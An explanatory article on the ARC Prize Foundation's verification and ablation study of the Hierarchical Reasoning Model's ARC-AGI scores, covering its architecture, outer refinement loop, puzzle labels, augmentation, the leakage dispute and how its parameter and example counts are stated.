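# The ARC Prize Foundation's analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's ARC-AGI scores

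## The model, the benchmark and the claimed scores

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small neural network for solving puzzles. Its best-known result was on ARC-AGI, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a system can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM, with 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored 40.3% on the first version of the benchmark, ahead of much larger language models. The paper credited a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow network handles planning and a fast one handles the details. In August 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on unpublished puzzles and published the results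 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The foundation largely confirmed the score but found that the two-speed design contributed little. Most of the performance came from repeatedly refining the answer and from training on the worked examples included with the test puzzles.

### The benchmark

An ARC-AGI task has a few demonstration pairs, usually two or three, and one or more test inputs. A demonstration pair is an input grid together with its correct output grid, and one hidden rule connects input to output in every pair. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to the test input. Here is an invented task small enough to print, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

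```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test

1 0 0     1 0 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0
0 0 0  →  1 0 0       0 2 0  →  0 2 0       0 0 3  →  ?
0 0 0     1 0 0       0 0 0     0 2 0       0 0 0
```

The colour runs down from its starting cell to the bottom edge, so the correct answer has a 3 at the right of the middle row and another directly below it. The first demonstration also fits the rule "colour the whole column", but the second excludes it. Real tasks have less obvious rules and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A solver may submit two answers for each test input and gets credit if either is correct. Researchers call this score pass@2.

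ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, has 400 public training tasks and a public evaluation set of another 400, on which researchers score their own models. The foundation keeps a semi-private evaluation set offline and uses it to check reported scores, since a model merely fitted to the public tasks should do much worse on hidden ones. The set is called semi-private because the foundation also uses it to test commercial models through their makers' services, so it cannot guarantee that the tasks will stay secret. The foundation tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and 120 from ARC-AGI-2.

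The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Its tasks more often require combining several rules, taking steps that depend on one another, or applying a rule differently depending on context. Calibration studies showed that people can still solve them, but the AI systems of 2025 did far worse on them than on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The foundation matched the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 for difficulty, so a model should score about the same on both. It never did this for ARC-AGI-1, where some gap between the two sets is normal.

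### One pass through the network

HRM receives a grid as a flat sequence of up to 900 tokens, one for each cell of a 30-by-30 grid. A learned token, the puzzle label, precedes them and identifies the task the grid belongs to. An input network $f_I$ turns the sequence $x$ into a set of vectors, $\tilde{x} = f_I(x)$, which stay available throughout the computation.

Two modules then work on the puzzle. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and Wang and colleagues gave them identical designs and dimensions. Each keeps a hidden state, a block of numbers that it rewrites as it goes. The L-module ("low-level") rewrites its state $z_L$ at every step, using its own previous state, the current state of the other module and the input:

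$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H,\, \tilde{x})$$

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old state. The H-module ("high-level") rewrites its state $z_H$ only at every $T$-th step, using its own previous state and whatever the L-module has arrived at:

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L)$$

Each cycle has $T$ steps, and one pass through the model has $N$ cycles. ARC Prize's baseline configuration sets both numbers to 2, so a pass runs L, L, H, L, L, H. An output network then computes the answer from the final H state, $\hat{y} = f_O(z_H)$, giving a colour for every cell of the grid at once. Unlike a language model using the chain-of-thought method, which "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" calls "a crutch", the model does not generate intermediate reasoning steps as text before it answers.

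HRM runs at two speeds to address a weakness of recurrent networks, which apply the same weights to their own state again and again. The state tends to settle quickly, after which further steps change almost nothing. According to *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the L-module settles towards a temporary equilibrium within each cycle, then the H-module updates, and its changed state gives the L-module a new problem to settle on. The paper calls this hierarchical convergence and argues that it lets the model do $N \times T$ steps of useful work, where an ordinary recurrent network would stall within the first $T$.

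Training such a network normally means storing every intermediate state and working back through all of them to compute how each weight should change. HRM instead uses a one-step gradient. It treats all but the last state of each module as constants and sends the correction back only through the output, the final H state, the final L state and the input, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The justification assumes that the network has reached a fixed point, where the exact gradient contains a factor $(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \dots$, of which HRM keeps only the $I$. However, two steps per cycle hardly guarantee that the L-module has reached a fixed point.

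### The outer loop and the halting signal

HRM usually runs the whole model more than once on the same puzzle, up to 16 times in the foundation's baseline. Each pass after the first starts from the hidden states of the previous pass. Sixteen passes update the L-module 64 times and the H-module 32 times.

During training, every one of these passes counts as a lesson of its own. For pass $m$, the procedure is:

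1. Run the model from the previous state, $(z^m, \hat{y}^m) \leftarrow \text{HRM}(z^{m-1}, x)$.
2. Compare the predicted grid $\hat{y}^m$ with the correct one and compute the loss, a number that measures the error.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then start pass $m+1$ from $z^m$.

Each pass receives the previous pass's state as a plain set of numbers, with no record of how they were computed, so corrections don't flow back to the earlier pass. The paper calls this procedure deep supervision. In effect, the network practices both starting a puzzle and improving a half-finished answer. Training updates the weights up to 16 times on each puzzle, where a conventional training step would update them once.

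The number of passes per puzzle depends on a learned signal, adaptive computation time (ACT). After each pass, a small extra output reads the H state and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, a value for halting and a value for continuing. The training target for halting is 1 if the current grid is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. Below the limit on passes, the target for continuing is the larger of the two values after the next pass. The loop stops when halting has the higher value, or at the limit. The procedure occasionally imposes a random minimum of two or more passes so that training also includes long runs. ACT saves computation because a new puzzle replaces each finished one in the batch.

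This matters less at test time, because the released implementation runs the maximum number of passes. The authors found that raising that maximum at test time helped a good deal on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC-AGI, which they put down to the ARC-AGI puzzles needing only a few transformations. When they decoded the model's intermediate states into grids, the Sudoku sequences looked like a search with backtracking. The ARC-AGI sequences showed small, steady corrections, which they compared to hill climbing.

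### A thousand answers and a vote

The network is only part of the system that produced the score. Before training, Wang and colleagues augmented the data with extra versions of each task, made by rotating, flipping and shifting its grids and by swapping colours. These changes leave the task's underlying idea intact. If the invented puzzle above is turned a quarter clockwise, the colour runs left instead of down, but still from its starting cell to the edge.

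At test time, the system also generates 1,000 augmented versions of each test input. HRM solves every one, and the system reverses the transformation on each answer, so that a rotated and recoloured grid returns to its original orientation and colours. The system then submits the two most common answers, the maximum allowed. This voting helps if the model's mistakes are spread across many different grids, since its correct answers are all the same.

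*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* states in its abstract that HRM reasons "in a single forward pass". That is a fair description of the inner computation. On ARC-AGI, though, HRM runs up to 16 passes on each of 1,000 versions of a task, so a submitted pair of answers can depend on 16,000 passes.

### The claims and their reception

The paper's main comparison was on ARC-AGI-1, where it reported 40.3% for HRM, 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. On ARC-AGI-2 it reported 5% for HRM, again ahead of the larger models. It also reported nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles and on finding the shortest path through 30-by-30 mazes. The chain-of-thought models scored zero on both. HRM started from random weights, with no pre-training on other data, and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. For ARC-AGI, that figure excludes the examples added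 by augmentation.

HRM's scores were only loosely comparable with the language models'. HRM's developers scored it themselves on the public evaluation set and took the language models' ARC-AGI scores from the official leaderboard. The language models were general-purpose systems, while this HRM had trained on grid puzzles and could do nothing else. These comparisons date from 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the foundation's December 2026 competition results scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

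*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the paper that introduced HRM, explains the model's design as well as reporting its scores. It argues that a standard transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it must answer. Chain-of-thought gets around this limit by putting the steps into language, but the outputs are long and the reasoning is brittle. According to the paper, the brain sustains long chains of thought without constantly translating them into words, and HRM borrows three of its features. Brain regions form a hierarchy, with higher areas building more abstract representations; the levels run at different speeds, as in slow theta waves (4–8 Hz) and fast gamma waves (30–100 Hz); and feedback connections let the brain refine a representation over time. The paper also likens deep supervision to the way neural rhythms regulate learning, and ACT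 to the switch between quick and deliberate thinking. A footnote adds that the two modules are "conceptual abstractions" and do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

The authors also looked for a trace of the brain's organisation inside the trained network. They used the participation ratio, which estimates over how many dimensions a set of states effectively spreads:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

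Here the $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of variance along the separate directions in which the states vary. The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. Over 100 Sudoku puzzles, the ratio was 89.95 for the H-module and 30.22 for the L-module. In an untrained copy the two were nearly equal, at 40.75 and 42.09, so the difference arises in training. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have a higher ratio than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with 2.98 in HRM. The HRM paper generously describes this as a close match, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The evidence also comes from Sudoku, so it has little bearing on where the ARC-AGI score came from. The paper's main support on that question was a comparison in which HRM scored more than twice as high as a plain transformer.

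The claim spread quickly, and some accounts exaggerated it. In a press release of July 21, 2025, Sapient Intelligence (2025) announced that the architecture "cracks" ARC-AGI, though it had scored only 40%. Two weeks later, TechTalks' *New brain-inspired AI model shows a more efficient path to reasoning* (2025) repeated the 40.3% score but named the rival model as "Claude 3", an older generation than the one in the paper. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* says HRM beat OpenAI's o3, but the paper compared it with the smaller o3-mini-high. ARC Prize said it tested HRM on the hidden tasks because of the model's popularity and novel approach. It counted more than 4 million views for discussions of HRM on X and over 475,000 for YouTube videos about it.

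## Checking the score, the training data and the parameter count

### The hidden test

ARC Prize verified outside systems only if they were open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finished in under 12 hours. On 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, HRM scored 32% in 9 hours 16 minutes and cost $148.50, or about $1.48 a task. On 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it scored 2% in 12 hours 35 minutes and cost $201. The second run exceeded the time limit, but about 50 minutes of it were spent on ten optional checkpoints that the foundation had chosen to include, and the foundation accepted the result.

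These costs are rather high for such a small model because each run included training as well as testing. To verify a language model, the foundation sends the hidden tasks to a finished system. HRM cannot attempt a task unless it has trained on that task's demonstration pairs, so every new set of tasks needs a new round of training. The hidden test therefore checked Sapient Intelligence's whole procedure on new tasks, not the particular trained network that had scored 40.3%. HRM's developers told the foundation that they were working on separating training from testing so that they could enter the model in the foundation's 2025 competition.

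### From 41% to 32%

The foundation gave the claimed public score as 41%, rather than the paper's 40.3%, so by its figures HRM scored nine points lower on the hidden tasks. It expected some fall because it had never matched the two ARC-AGI-1 sets for difficulty, and it described this one as "on the high side of normal variation". The foundation thought the hidden score could have fallen to about 10% or less if HRM had been badly overfitted, meaning that it suited the public tasks so closely that it failed on others.

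Earlier results support that reading. The table compares both of HRM's scores with those of five systems reported in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024).

| System | Public set | Semi-private set | Share of public score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program-writing method, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | 102% |
| HRM | 41% | 32% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 67% |
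| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 56% |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 44% |

HRM kept more of its score than most of the other systems, while Icecuber's score dropped a lot. The three language models were barely adapted to the benchmark and still lost between a third and a half of their scores, so the hidden tasks are probably harder than the public ones. The foundation could not be sure of this in 2024, because the sets were small and the language models' training data might have included the public answers.

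Chance could also account for much of the fall. If each task counts as an independent trial, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the hidden and public scores this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{100}} \approx 0.047 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{400}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 4.7 and 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4.7^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 5.3$ points, so a nine-point fall is about 1.7 standard errors. Even if HRM were equally good at both sets, a gap at least that large would turn up about 9% of the time. The 95% interval for the true change runs from a rise of one point to a fall of 19. A test on 100 tasks can rule out a collapse, but it says little about mild overfitting. The calculation also leaves out the variation between one training run and the next, which a single run cannot reveal.

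On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5% on the public set and 2% on the hidden one, a difference of three or four tasks out of 120. The standard errors of the two scores are about 2.0 and 1.3 points, so the drop is roughly 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. The foundation had matched the two sets for difficulty, so harder tasks probably don't explain the drop, but chance easily could. The foundation did not regard 2% as meaningful progress on ARC-AGI-2.

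HRM's score on the semi-private set also changes its comparison with language models, because the leaderboard scores that Wang and colleagues quoted for those models come from that set. HRM's 32% is still well ahead of Claude 3.7's 21.2%, but slightly behind o3-mini-high's 34.5%, a gap too small to rank the two systems.

In November 2025 the foundation announced ARC Prize Verified, a more formal programme that certifies scores on hidden tasks and has a panel of outside academics to oversee the method. It said self-reported scores are hard to compare because they differ in their choice of data, their prompts and much else. Its current testing policy keeps the limits on cost and time, and staff now also audit the code of outside submissions. They accept a new score only if it is within 10 points of the public one on ARC-AGI-1, or within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, so HRM's gaps of nine and three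 points would both just pass. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* now lists HRM at 2.0% on ARC-AGI-2, among many entries whose scores the foundation has not checked.

### The puzzle label

HRM's code splits each ARC-AGI task into separate input-output pairs, whereas a person sees the demonstration pairs and the test input together, as does a language model in its prompt. In both training and testing, HRM's network receives only one input grid and one puzzle label (`puzzle_id` in the code). The label combines an identifier for the task with a code for the augmentation applied to it. It points to one row in a large table of learned numbers, and that row is the network's only information about which rule to apply.

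In the invented task, a colour runs down to the bottom edge. During training, HRM receives the first demonstration's input with the task's label, and the training procedure adjusts both the network and the label's numbers to bring the output closer to the correct grid. It does the same with the second demonstration. By the time HRM receives the test input, the label should stand for something like "extend the colour downwards". The version turned a quarter clockwise needs its own label, because its colour has to run left. The test input contains only a single coloured cell, so with an untrained label the network would have no information about which direction to extend it.

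HRM therefore learns the rule during training, by changing its weights, and only applies it at test time. The foundation called this a major limitation, since the model can handle only puzzles whose labels it has trained on. HRM's developers told the foundation that they had tried giving the network the demonstrations as context instead. They said this worked well in earlier versions of the model on larger ARC-like datasets, but labels did significantly better on ARC itself, where examples are scarce. They also said adapting the present design to take demonstrations would be a complex engineering job. The foundation didn't repeat the comparison, so the claim that labels work better depends on the developers' account.

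In *Bluesky Thread* (dorialexander, 2025), the commentator N8 Programs admired the architecture but thought the label was the "one red flag" in the paper. To N8 Programs, "memorizing a bag of functions and recalling one with a pre-determined ID" seemed contrary to the purpose of ARC-AGI, which is to test generalisation from a few examples. N8 Programs suggested that the developers could keep the evaluation tasks out of the main training run and give each one a new label at test time. They could then use augmentation to expand each task's three or so demonstrations into 20 or 30, and train the new label on those. N8 Programs expected this to produce similar scores, because HRM learned so much from so few examples.

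### The leakage dispute

Since every label needs training, the training data had to include the evaluation tasks. The first version of the HRM paper explained this badly, describing the starting data as "all input-output example pairs in the training and the evaluation sets". On a natural reading, that includes the test pairs, whose outputs HRM was supposed to predict. Training on those would have made the 40.3% score invalid.

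Some readers then checked the released code and confirmed that the training data included the evaluation tasks. Others replied that this was legitimate and that the benchmark's terminology had caused the confusion. In ARC-AGI, "train" can refer to the 400 tasks of the public training set or to the demonstration pairs inside any task, including an evaluation task. The paper used "example pairs" to mean demonstration pairs. The researchers had trained on those and withheld the test outputs.

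A later version of the paper is clearer. It lists all the pairs for the training set, but only "all demonstration pairs along with test inputs" for the evaluation set, and it states that the reported results come from comparing HRM's answers with withheld test outputs. A test input can't teach the network the answer without an output to compare its prediction with. ARC Prize, which had worked with the code, also concluded that there was no leakage. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in the official data, with the 419 test inputs of the 400 evaluation tasks reserved for scoring. The hidden test is stronger evidence than these descriptions, because HRM solved about a third of the tasks and Sapient Intelligence did not have the answers.

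Leakage would mean that the test answers had got into the training data. The benchmark gives every solver demonstration pairs, and HRM was not the first system to adjust its weights using them, a method called test-time training. The later paper *How to Train Your HRM* treats test-time training as necessary for this kind of model because each task involves an entirely new transformation.

HRM had already trained on every rule in the test, in up to about a thousand versions, so its score measures how well it applied those rules to new inputs. Many readers had assumed that it learned general skills from one set of puzzles and then faced unfamiliar ones. The score doesn't show whether a trained HRM could solve an unfamiliar task, because HRM couldn't attempt one without further training. The language models in the paper's comparison had to infer each rule from the prompt, with their weights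 fixed.

One of the readers who had raised the alarm accepted that there was no foul play but was still less impressed by the result. Training on the demonstrations is a different achievement from learning from them in context. The evaluation tasks are also harder than those in the training set, and because HRM trained on both, its score is no evidence that it could learn from the easier tasks and generalise to the harder ones. The foundation separately tested how much the training set helped by training on the evaluation tasks alone.

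### What "27 million parameters" leaves out

The 27 million parameters reported for HRM don't include its table of puzzle labels. Neri and colleagues counted 27,276,290 parameters in the official version's network and another 448,720,384 in the labels, since there are about 876,000 labels with 512 learned numbers each. The labels make up 94% of the total of 476 million. Published counts normally leave them out, including the counts Neri and colleagues use for their own comparisons.

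There is a good case for including the label numbers in the parameter count. HRM learns them in training, just as it learns the rest of the network, and can't solve a single ARC-AGI task without them. At four bytes per number, a trained copy that could still answer all its tasks would take up about 1.9 gigabytes, compared with 0.1 for the network alone. The labels also provide a lot of room for memorising, with about 467,000 numbers per task, while the grids of an average task's training pairs contain at most about 7,500 cells. Memorising those grids would not by itself produce the right answer to a new input, but so much storage makes it hard to call the model tiny.

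However, each pass through HRM uses only one label, so the computation involves the 27 million network parameters and 512 label numbers, but none of the other 876,000 or so labels. The size of the table depends on how many tasks and augmented versions the developers include, and many of its rows must hold nearly the same rule in different orientations or colours. The foundation found that 300 versions of each task worked almost as well as 1,000, and using 300 would shrink the table to about 148 million numbers without changing the network. One could also compare a label to the demonstrations in a language model's prompt, which nobody counts as parameters, although a prompt, unlike a label, requires no training.

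The smaller parameter count is right for judging how much computation a pass requires, while the larger count, 476 million, is right for judging how much HRM had to learn to get its score. The larger count is still small compared with large language models, but it is more than 17 times the advertised figure.

### What "1,000 examples" leaves out

The figure of 1,000 examples has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues described the ARC training data as "only the official dataset (~1000 examples)". Each "example" is a whole task, and there were 960: the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the 400 evaluation tasks and 160 from ConceptARC, a related benchmark. According to Neri and colleagues, these tasks supplied 3,988 input-output pairs, which augmentation turned into 3,633,426 training sequences, or about 911 for each original pair.

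A task that uses every colour has up to $8 \times 9! = 2{,}903{,}040$ possible versions, because a grid has eight orientations, counting rotations and mirror images, and the procedure also shuffles the nine colours other than black. The code is set to generate 1,000 extra versions of each task and remove duplicates. Some tasks end up with far fewer, since one that uses a single colour besides black has at most 72 distinct versions.

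Readers disagreed about whether augmented data should count. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper by Wang and colleagues, one commenter doubted that a network could learn from 1,000 examples without overfitting. Another, after reading the code, pointed out the thousandfold augmentation and argued that in Sudoku the extra puzzles revealed a lot about the rules. A third replied that they revealed only the puzzle's symmetries. That reply also holds for ARC-AGI. The network can learn from rotated or recoloured tasks that the underlying idea doesn't depend on direction or colour, but these tasks introduce no new idea. "About 1,000" is a fair count of the different tasks that people had to design, but it understates how much material the network trained on.

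Augmentation also helps to explain why HRM didn't seem to overfit. An epoch usually means one pass through all the training data, but Neri and colleagues explain that in HRM's code, each epoch uses only one version of each task. With about 900 versions per task on average, each version would come up only about 55 times in 50,000 epochs. dorialexander was struck by the number of epochs and took it to mean 50,000 repetitions of the same data, which would normally lead to overfitting.

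## The ARC Prize experiments on which parts mattered

The hidden test confirmed most of HRM's score but did not show which parts of the system produced it. To find out, ARC Prize ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and keep the rest. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at Ndea, an AI lab that Chollet co-founded, led the work. He varied the two-speed architecture, the outer loop, the set of training tasks and the amount of augmentation. All the scores are pass@2 on the 400 public evaluation tasks, so they are comparable to the claimed 41%, not the verified 32%.

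### A transformer in place of the two modules

Schürholt replaced the H-module and L-module with one ordinary transformer of about the same size, 27 million parameters. He left the rest of the pipeline alone, including the puzzle labels, the vote and the outer loop. The transformer came within about five points of HRM. When both models made only one pass on each puzzle, they scored the same. HRM did better with more passes, though its lead shrank again at the higher pass counts.

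The replacement was not quite a conventional transformer, because the outer loop ran it repeatedly on its own earlier state. ARC Prize compared this arrangement to the Universal Transformer, an older design that also puts a refinement loop around a transformer and learns when to stop. HRM's two modules are themselves small transformers, so the experiment tested whether it helps to split the network in two and run the halves at different speeds. On ARC-AGI-1, the split improved performance only slightly, if at all.

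Schürholt also kept the two modules and varied how many steps each one takes. Using more or fewer steps than the baseline of two each lowered the score. The steps inside a pass therefore have some effect, but the developers may have chosen two each because it scored best on these same public tasks.

The two models had the same number of parameters, but HRM did about three times as much computation per pass. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), the paper that introduced HRM's smaller successor TRM, explains that each HRM module has four layers and that one pass runs a module six times. That makes 24 layers of computation, compared with eight for a transformer of the same size. ARC Prize acknowledged that this difference might explain part of HRM's lead. But extra steps inside the pass lowered HRM's score, so computation alone is not an obvious explanation.

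Schürholt also didn't tune the transformer's training settings, and the pipeline had been built for HRM. Tuning could only have narrowed the gap or reversed it. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and scored slightly higher than HRM. It used a different training method, so it can't replace the missing experiment, but much of its improvement over an earlier version came from ordinary changes such as more varied data and eight layers instead of four. Both weaknesses in the foundation's comparison favoured HRM, so it matters more that HRM's lead was small.

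The lead is also small enough to be partly chance. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the two scores as 39.0% for HRM and 35.7% for the transformer, a gap of about 13 tasks. Since both models attempted the same 400 tasks, the uncertainty depends on how often only one of them succeeded. If HRM alone solved $a$ tasks and the transformer alone solved $b$, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a-b}{400}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{a+b}}{400}.$$

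ARC Prize's analysis doesn't report $a$ and $b$. If the models disagreed on 60 tasks, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the gap about 1.7 standard errors. If they disagreed on 100, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the gap about 1.3 standard errors. HRM was ahead at every number of passes above one, which makes it less likely that the gap is due to chance alone, though the test tasks were the same each time. The foundation reported no repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much of the gap a different random start would remove.

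These findings don't apply to HRM's other puzzles. The inner recursion seems to matter more on the hard Sudoku set than on ARC-AGI. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM scored 46.4% on that set with a single cycle of one L step, 55.0% with the usual two cycles of two, and 61.6% with three cycles of three, after which more steps brought no clear gain.

### The outer loop

The number of passes made far more difference. Schürholt trained versions of HRM with different limits on the outer loop. A second pass, which let the model refine its first answer once, raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. Jolicoeur-Martineau puts the single-pass score at 19%, which would mean roughly 32% with two passes and 38% with eight. The full model scored 39%, so nearly all of the gain came within the first eight passes. A difference of 20 points is 80 tasks out of 400, far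 too many to attribute to chance.

Training HRM to go over its answers repeatedly improves its score even when it makes only one pass at test time. To check whether the benefit came from refining answers during the test, Schürholt varied the number of passes in training and testing separately. He tested a model trained with up to 16 passes using 1, 4, 8 and 16 passes, then compared it with models that used the same number in training and testing. With one pass at test time, the model trained with up to 16 scored more than 15 points higher than the model trained with one. Neither could refine its answer during the test, so the whole difference came from training.

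If the weaker of those two models is the one that scored 19%, the stronger scored at least 34% in a single pass. All the further passes at test time would then add only about five points. This fits what Wang and colleagues observed, that extra computation at test time hardly helped on ARC-AGI.

ARC Prize did not establish why practice at refinement should improve a first answer. The HRM paper suggests that deep supervision gives the H-module more frequent feedback and acts as a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. Another possibility is that the loop exposes the network to many different starting states for the same puzzle, much as augmentation exposes it to many versions of the same task. The improvement does not seem to come from more weight updates. Each pass brings one, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that when the number of training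 iterations is fixed, every extra pass on one puzzle replaces a pass on another.

The same trade-off may explain why ACT, the learned halting signal, improved the score as well as saving computation. A model that always trains for 16 passes spends many of them on puzzles it has already solved, while ACT lets it move on to others. Schürholt found that ACT reduced the number of passes in training and scored only a few points better than a fixed 16. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM's code runs the model a second time at every training step only to compute the target for continuing, which offsets some of the saving. The released code always uses the maximum number of passes at test time, so the foundation left open whether halting early would help or hurt there.

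ARC Prize called the outer loop "under-documented". The HRM paper describes the loop in detail, with equations and pseudocode, but reports no ARC-AGI score without it. Jolicoeur-Martineau also complained that the paper has no ablation table and relies on biological arguments, which makes it hard to tell which parts help and why.

### The HRM paper's own baseline

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a transformer, and their result looks very different from the foundation's. Their baseline, "Direct pred", scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1, against HRM's 40.3%. The paper calls this "more than a twofold performance improvement", although the ratio is 1.9. A reader could reasonably conclude from this comparison that the architecture accounted for about half of HRM's score.

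The foundation's experiments suggest another reading, which is clearest when the architecture and the loop are varied separately. The table uses Jolicoeur-Martineau's figures from the foundation's analysis. The figure for a transformer without the loop is inferred from ARC Prize's remark that the two models performed equally well with one pass.

| | One pass, no loop | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
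| Transformer | about 19% (inferred) | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

Adding the loop to the transformer gains about 17 points. Adding the two-speed architecture gains nothing measurable without the loop and 3.3 points with it. A reader who compares only the top left of the table with the bottom right will see a 20-point gain and could credit it to either change.

The HRM paper seems to have made this diagonal comparison. It says the baseline "retains the exact training setup of HRM but swaps in a Transformer architecture", which sounds like only the architecture changed. Two sentences later, it attributes the improvement to "HRM's hierarchical framework and implementing ACT", so at least two things changed. ACT sets the number of passes, which only matters if there is an outer loop.

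The paper doesn't state whether the baseline had an outer loop. It seems not to have had one, since its score of 21.0% is close to what both models managed in a single pass and nearly 15 points below the foundation's looped transformer. But "exact training setup" could include deep supervision, in which case some other difference between the two transformers must explain the gap. Either way, the 21% baseline is poor evidence that the hierarchy helps, because a transformer of the same size did much better when the foundation ran it in HRM's full pipeline.

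### Training on the evaluation tasks alone

Besides the 400 evaluation tasks, HRM had trained on 560 others, which could have helped by teaching general skills, such as recognising objects or continuing patterns. Schürholt removed the 560 other tasks and trained HRM only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on the full data.

ARC Prize concluded that transferring learning between tasks had limited benefits and that most of the performance came from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". HRM had no test answers to memorise, so it stored each task's rule instead. ARC Prize later described this more precisely, writing that training encodes "a program that performs the task" in the network's weights.

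The foundation therefore classed HRM as test-time training with no pre-training, and called it fundamentally similar to CompressARC, an earlier system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu. CompressARC goes further by training a new, randomly initialised network on each task alone, and it outputs one answer. In its review of the year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) reported that CompressARC had 76,000 parameters and scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, one percentage point lower than the figure in the HRM analysis. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. CompressARC uses gradient descent to search for the shortest description of a task's grids, on the principle that a short enough description must have captured the rule.

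HRM also differs greatly from Liao and Gu's network. Wang and colleagues describe that network as carefully designed for ARC-AGI and equivariant, meaning its design guarantees that a transformed input produces a correspondingly transformed output. HRM lacks this guarantee and must learn these symmetries from augmented examples. It also trains a single network on hundreds of tasks at once, so even in the 31% run, training on one evaluation task could improve results on others.

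A stricter experiment would have trained a separate HRM on each evaluation task. ARC Prize did not have time to run it, but speculated that the result would be close to Liao and Gu's 21%. If so, the foundation's conclusion that transfer between tasks has limited benefit needs qualifying. Schürholt measured a drop from 41% to 31% without the other 560 tasks, and removing the other evaluation tasks would lower the score from 31% to 21%. Learning across tasks would then account for 20 of the 41 points. Even the ten points Schürholt measured are a quarter of the score, and a drop of 40 tasks is too large to be noise.

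The result establishes that HRM can reach about three-quarters of its score without a separate set of easier puzzles, but not how well it would do if trained on one task alone. Comparing HRM with CompressARC can't settle that question because the two networks are so different.

HRM is transductive, meaning it produces the output grid directly, while an inductive system first writes an explicit program and then runs it. Researchers can decode HRM's intermediate grids, but the rule that connects them stays implicit in the weights. ARC Prize hypothesized that this approach "will not generalize" and asked whether the same kind of refinement might work with systems that write explicit programs, but it tested neither idea.

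### How much augmentation helps

Schürholt varied augmentation in the training data and in the final vote. He trained models on different numbers of versions of each task, then reduced the number of answers in each model's vote. The vote couldn't include answers from more versions than the model had trained on, because each version needs its own trained puzzle label.

Augmentation improved the score considerably, but relatively few versions of each task provided most of the benefit. HRM did nearly as well with 300 versions as with the paper's 1,000. With only 30, it came "within 4%" of the best score, which probably means four percentage points. Again, chance could produce a difference close to that size on 400 tasks.

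The versions mattered more for training than for voting, since models trained on many versions lost relatively little accuracy when Schürholt used fewer of them in the vote. Using 300 versions for both training and voting would cut the maximum number of passes per test input from 16,000 to 4,800 with little loss of accuracy. ARC Prize did not test rotations, reflections and colour changes separately, so it remained unclear which of them helped most.

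### Sapient Intelligence's response

HRM's developers cooperated with the analysis, and ARC Prize thanked them for their responsiveness. They do not appear to have responded directly to its findings about the architecture, and they have kept to their original account in later statements. In a November 2025 interview with Fortune, three months after the analysis, co-founder William Chen recalled the first benchmark results and credited only "a change in the architecture" for the model's depth of reasoning (Roytburg, 2025, *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*). In a May 2026 press release for a new language model, HRM-Text, Sapient Intelligence (2026) said that the model's hierarchical design "goes beyond standard transformer design".

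The paper on that model comes closer to an answer because it includes the kind of comparison the foundation's experiment lacked. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained HRM and several alternatives with about the same total computation. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test that requires some arithmetic, the one-billion-parameter HRM scored 82.2%. A looped transformer of the same size scored 76.2%, and a deeper, unlooped one with three billion parameters scored 77.0%. *HRM-Text* concludes, more modestly than the press release, that looped and recurrent designs in general can make better use of a fixed training budget, and that HRM is "one effective point in this broader architecture-design space".

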